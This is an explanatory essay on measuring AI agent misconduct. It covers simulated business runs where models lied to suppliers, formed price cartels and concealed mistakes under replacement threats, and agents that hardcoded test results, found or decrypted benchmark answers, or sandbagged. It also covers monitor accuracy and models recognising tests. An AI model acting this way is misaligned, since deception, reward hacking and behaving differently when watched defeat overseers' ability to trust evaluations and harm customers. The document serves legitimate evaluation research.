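Suppose Petra's agent conceals a mistaken payment 60% of the time when threatened with replacement, and 2% of the time otherwise. If half of the generated scenarios contain a threat, the measured rate is $0.5 \times 0.60 + 0.5 \times 0.02 = 31\%$. If threats occur in 1% of real jobs, the same agent conceals a mistaken payment about 2.6% of the time in real use.

### The simulator's own assumptions

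Invented tools widen what researchers can test. They add entities and actions that a designer would otherwise have to program, and can add them in response to what the agent has just done. But the invented world behaves as a language model predicts, which may differ from how a real one behaves. A real bank, for example, may not let anyone delete a payment without leaving a record. An agent that used Petra's imaginary deletion tool would have shown that it was willing to hide a mistake, which is worth knowing, but it might pose no danger to her firm.

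Real software also has faults that a simulator is unlikely to generate, such as the flaws in OpenAI's package store that let agents reach the internet. A simulated package store would have had those flaws only if the language model had happened to include them. A copy of real software is therefore a more informative test for this kind of failure, even though the test's designers chose its contents in advance.

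*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) concludes that an audit's results can also be sensitive to the materials the auditor is given. It varied what Petri auditors received and measured how the judge's scores of the same target changed. Every auditor had 60 turns to plan and carry out its audit of a coding agent. Some conditions provided a codebase, and others provided transcripts of the target's runs on a related benchmark, such as AgentHarm when the audit tested whether the target follows harmful instructions. Follow-up experiments on reward hacking tried giving auditors a benchmark's abstract without transcripts, and a library of codebases to browse.

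An auditor that has just read AgentHarm transcripts may well build scenarios that resemble AgentHarm's and leave out the same things. A Petri score therefore needs the same kind of disclosure as a score from a harness. Readers need to know which model was the auditor and what it had read.

### A simulated year in business

Short tests can miss behaviour that develops slowly. In Vending-Bench 2, from the company Andon Labs, an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent manages stock, prices, orders and daily fees, and negotiates with suppliers, some of them adversarial. A run covers many millions of tokens. In a variant called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents compete.

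The agent's aim in Vending-Bench is to maximise its money balance, which doesn't reflect how it earns the money, so Andon Labs also reads the run logs. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. The model also planned to make a competitor a dependent wholesale customer and dictate his prices. In the Arena, where it competed against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 was the only model to start a price-fixing arrangement.

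A later model, Claude Opus 5, also invented competitors' quotes. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it broke 11 truces with other agents, while GPT broke two and Kimi broke one. It recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, but later proposed setting price floors and dividing products among the competitors. It paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs.

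A successful cartel raises the agent's balance, and so does an unpaid refund. The score can therefore move in the opposite direction from the conduct. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. It still joined price cartels, though less often, and the company found no examples of the deception it had seen in earlier models. A reader who saw only the leaderboard would have thought Opus 4.8 was simply a worse agent. (Some of the lost income may have had nothing to do with honesty.)

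Long runs are expensive, so there are few of them. The headline score on Vending-Bench 2 is an average over five runs. With five runs whose final balances have standard deviation $s$, and assuming the balances are roughly normal, the 95% interval for the true average is

$$\bar{x} \pm 2.78\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{5}} \approx \bar{x} \pm 1.24\,s$$

If the balances had a standard deviation of $2,000, the average would be uncertain by about $2,500 in either direction. Rare misconduct is even harder to measure. A behaviour that occurs in 10% of runs has a $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ chance of not appearing in any of the five runs. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the underlying rate is about 43% to 95%. That is enough to show that the behaviour is common in those simulations, but the interval is too wide to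 tell whether Fable 5 forms cartels more often than a model whose rate is, say, 60%.

### Jobs that nobody designed as a test

Vending-Bench is still a simulation scored by a rule. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety, uses projects of the kind people post on freelancing sites. IT Brew reports that the best agents now do passable work on about a fifth of the jobs, up from 2.5% a year earlier. Mantas Mazeika, one of the researchers, described the earlier output as almost entirely "garbage".

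The faked 3D renderings that led to CheatBench came from these jobs, although the index wasn't designed to measure cheating. Real work is probably most useful as a source of behaviours that designers wouldn't have listed but can then measure in a fixed test.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* scores records of actual coding work. For each kind of misconduct, the researchers gave Claude Fable an informal description, annotated transcripts that contained the behaviour, and finished rubrics for other behaviours. Fable drafted a detailed rubric, which the researchers reviewed and rewrote by hand. They judged separately whether a case was "consequential", for example because the agent had done something destructive and hard to reverse or had sent unreviewed code into a live product.

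The researchers took particular care to avoid false positives in severe cases. This makes each severe case more credible, but it also makes the count more likely to be too low than too high.

A real job also happens only once. If an agent deletes a company's test data, researchers can't return the company to its earlier state to see what another model would have done. Comparing how often models do such damage is risky too, because users choose different models for different work. A model trusted with database migrations has more chances to destroy data than one used to write documentation. In a fixed test, every model gets the same tasks, and researchers can run each task a hundred times.

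### What the scores of 21,730 runs left out

Reading traces avoids some of these problems, since researchers can apply it to existing benchmarks. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, completing 21,730 runs at a cost of about $40,000. They then searched some of the transcripts with Docent, a program that uses language models to find passages matching a written description. Their main analysis covered 1,634 transcripts from AssistantBench, SciCode (scientific programming) and CORE-Bench (reproducing published research). They also examined τ-bench's airline tasks.

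| What the traces showed | What the score recorded |
|---|---|
| In eight cases on AssistantBench, an agent found the benchmark's stored answer on Hugging Face or in a paper online | The same credit as for real research |
| Agents on SciCode and CORE-Bench wrote plausible results directly into their code to get past the tests | A pass, if the tests accepted the result |
| An agent booked a flight with the wrong credit card | A failure, as if it had booked nothing |
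| An agent declined to answer, but conflicting instructions led it to submit its explanation as the answer | A wrong answer |
| A ready-made τ-bench agent carried examples taken from the test itself | A normal-looking score |

The last fault was in the benchmark's official code. Kapoor and colleagues found it only after paying for the runs, and they discarded the results.

The traces also changed how some failures should be interpreted. Under AssistantBench's instructions, agents should not guess. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found enough information to answer correctly but didn't answer because it wasn't sure, while some agents that guessed from common patterns scored higher. In about 40% of failed tasks on the three main benchmarks, the agent met at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Agents that succeeded may have met obstacles too, so this figure doesn't show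 how many failures the environment caused.

Agents that checked their own answers were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This is a correlation, and it may arise because easy tasks leave agents more time to check and are also easier to complete successfully.

The team tested Docent's reliability by reading a sample of the logs it had flagged. This lets them estimate how many flags were correct, but not how much misconduct Docent missed.

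Other testers have found similar faults by reading transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 transcripts and reports refusals and problems with tools. A refusal in a test of dangerous capabilities looks like inability unless somebody reads the transcript. NIST has encouraged other evaluators to analyse their transcripts, look for cheating and share what they find.

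### Who reads all of this?

People can't read most of these records, so language models usually read them instead. Hall and Thompson (2026) note in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that Wijk and colleagues, investigating the attack on Hugging Face, spent roughly $400,000 on model use to analyse the agents' transcripts and 1.2 million fragments of files from the agents' message board. That is ten times what Kapoor and colleagues paid to produce all 21,730 of their runs.

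OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which AI auditors caught about 98% of reward hacking in agents' logs but raised three false alarms for every two real catches. The auditors also detected 71% to 81% of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), in examples that were all synthetic. The study is probably Hall and Thompson's, since both accounts discuss the same $400,000 investigation.

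The two halves of that result are compatible because most runs are honest. Let $\pi$ be the share of runs with reward hacking, $s$ the share of those that the auditor catches, and $f$ the share of honest runs that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are right is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

If 2% of 100,000 runs contain reward hacking, an auditor with $s = 0.98$ and $f = 0.03$ catches 1,960 of the 2,000 real cases. It also flags 2,940 of the 98,000 honest runs, so only 40% of its flags are right. OpenTools reports the same percentage for an auditor that clears 97% of honest runs. At ten minutes per flag, a person would need over 800 hours to review all 4,900 flags. If 20% of the runs contained reward hacking, about 89% of the same auditor's flags would be right.

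Published accuracy figures can mislead for this reason. METR's *MALT* (2025) contains 10,919 agent transcripts labelled for reward hacking, sandbagging and related behaviour. The best monitors caught 80% to 90% of true cases at a false-positive rate of 5%. In the example with 2% reward hacking, if a monitor caught 85% of cases at that rate, about 26% of its flags would be correct. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) pairs examples of misconduct with harmless ones and reports misses and false alarms separately. For most monitors, reducing one kind of error increased the other.

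Narrower definitions can do better. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) looks mainly for fabrication, which it defines as a submitted value that matches the right answer but appears neither in anything the agent read nor in the output of any code it ran. On 97 tasks, the detector flagged half of GPT-Sol's runs as reaching the answer without doing the work, compared with about one in eight for Claude Opus and Sonnet. The team checked all 63 verdicts against Sonnet and GPT-Sol by hand and agreed with every one.

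It also tested for misses by inserting the right answer into runs that the detector had cleared. The detector flagged 36 of the 38 runs in which no code had produced the inserted answer, and 2 of the 45 in which code had produced it. Inserted cases may be easier to detect than real ones. Gemini's measured rate of reward hacking was 25.8% of all runs, or 36.2% of the runs that the detector could classify. The rate could be as high as 54.6% if every unclassified run was reward hacking.

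Giving an auditor more information doesn't always help it find violations. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, describes a simulation by AISI in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations in the logs of GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it had a log of actions, and 51% when AISI added the agent's full written reasoning. OpenAI doesn't say in its report how many logs were involved or why the auditor did worse. AISI warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots, and OpenAI had temporarily asked it to use only OpenAI models to process the full reasoning.

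METR, by contrast, found that access to the agent's reasoning was key to detecting sandbagging. The findings may differ because the types of misconduct differ. An agent that fails on purpose can take the same actions as one that fails despite trying, so only its reasoning reveals the intent. When the log already shows a forbidden act, the reasoning may mainly supply an excuse that the auditor accepts.

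Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that judges who read one trace at a time miss failures that appear only when somebody compares several. On the message board at OpenAI, one agent's note about a server might have looked harmless to a judge who didn't see that hundreds of other agents had used it. But having an auditor search the whole collection of traces doesn't scale well.

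### Deciding what counts as misconduct

An auditor needs to be told what to look for, however it gets its material. The instructions for detectors in *RH-Detect* (2026) define reward hacking broadly enough to include sandbagging and flattering an evaluator. Detectors must estimate the probability that "the user would want you to flag this as a potential reward hack", so two careful judges could disagree because they imagine different users. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* defines fabrication without referring to what a user would want, but under its definition an agent could also be judged to have fabricated a value that it remembered from training or worked out correctly without running code.

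The business simulations have the same difficulty. Most people would call a secret price-fixing agreement misconduct. An invented quote from a rival supplier is a lie, though some human negotiators would consider it normal bargaining. Breaking a truce with a competitor might benefit customers if the truce was an agreement to keep prices high. TechRepublic's count of 11 broken truces doesn't separate harmful breaks from beneficial ones, so we can't treat it as a count of harms.

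A generated environment or a real job can bring out behaviour that nobody predicted, but researchers can measure how often it occurs only after someone has written a rubric for it. That rubric can omit things, just as a goal condition can. If the traces are saved, researchers can apply a better rubric later, as Anthropic did when it searched its old security tests for signs of internet access.

### When the model recognises the test

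Models can also work out that they are being tested. BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. When Anthropic ran it on Claude Opus 4.6, the model began to suspect that one question came from a benchmark. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*, the model went through a list of known benchmarks, ruled out GAIA after checking 122 of its questions, and identified BrowseComp. BrowseComp's public answer file is encrypted, but the model found the encryption method and the password in the benchmark's public code. Its web tool couldn't read the file, so it found another copy on Hugging Face and wrote a program that decrypted all the answers.

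This was rare. Anthropic found 11 cases in which answers had come from benchmark materials, according to a summary of its account, *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*. Most involved ordinary leaks, such as a paper that printed the answer. The model identified the test in two runs.

The effect on the BrowseComp score was small. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 reports that the company blocked the leaks and ran the 11 questions again. The model still answered eight correctly, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also corrected a separate score after an improved detector found three cases that the original one had missed. A test of honesty would be less reliable than a test of search ability like BrowseComp, because an agent that recognises the test might behave well only while taking it.

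Exame reports that, in a study from November 2026, OpenAI counted how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated. They did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes that OpenAI analysed from real use of Codex, its coding agent. The rates on that test may not apply to others. Models also voiced suspicion during real work, so a written suspicion doesn't prove that a model can tell a test from real work.

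A model that never mentions being tested may still suspect it. Exame describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Later work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava found that a hint can shape the written steps without being explicitly mentioned, so the percentages may overstate how misleading some of this reasoning is.

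OpenAI's comparison suggests a way to check generated environments. If a model says it suspects a test in 80% of simulated jobs and 10% of real ones, something in the simulation is showing it that the job isn't real, and its good behaviour there is weak evidence about real work. Researchers could revise the scenarios until the two rates were close. They would still have to compare the model's behaviour with records of real jobs, since a model can be equally unsuspecting in two situations and act differently.
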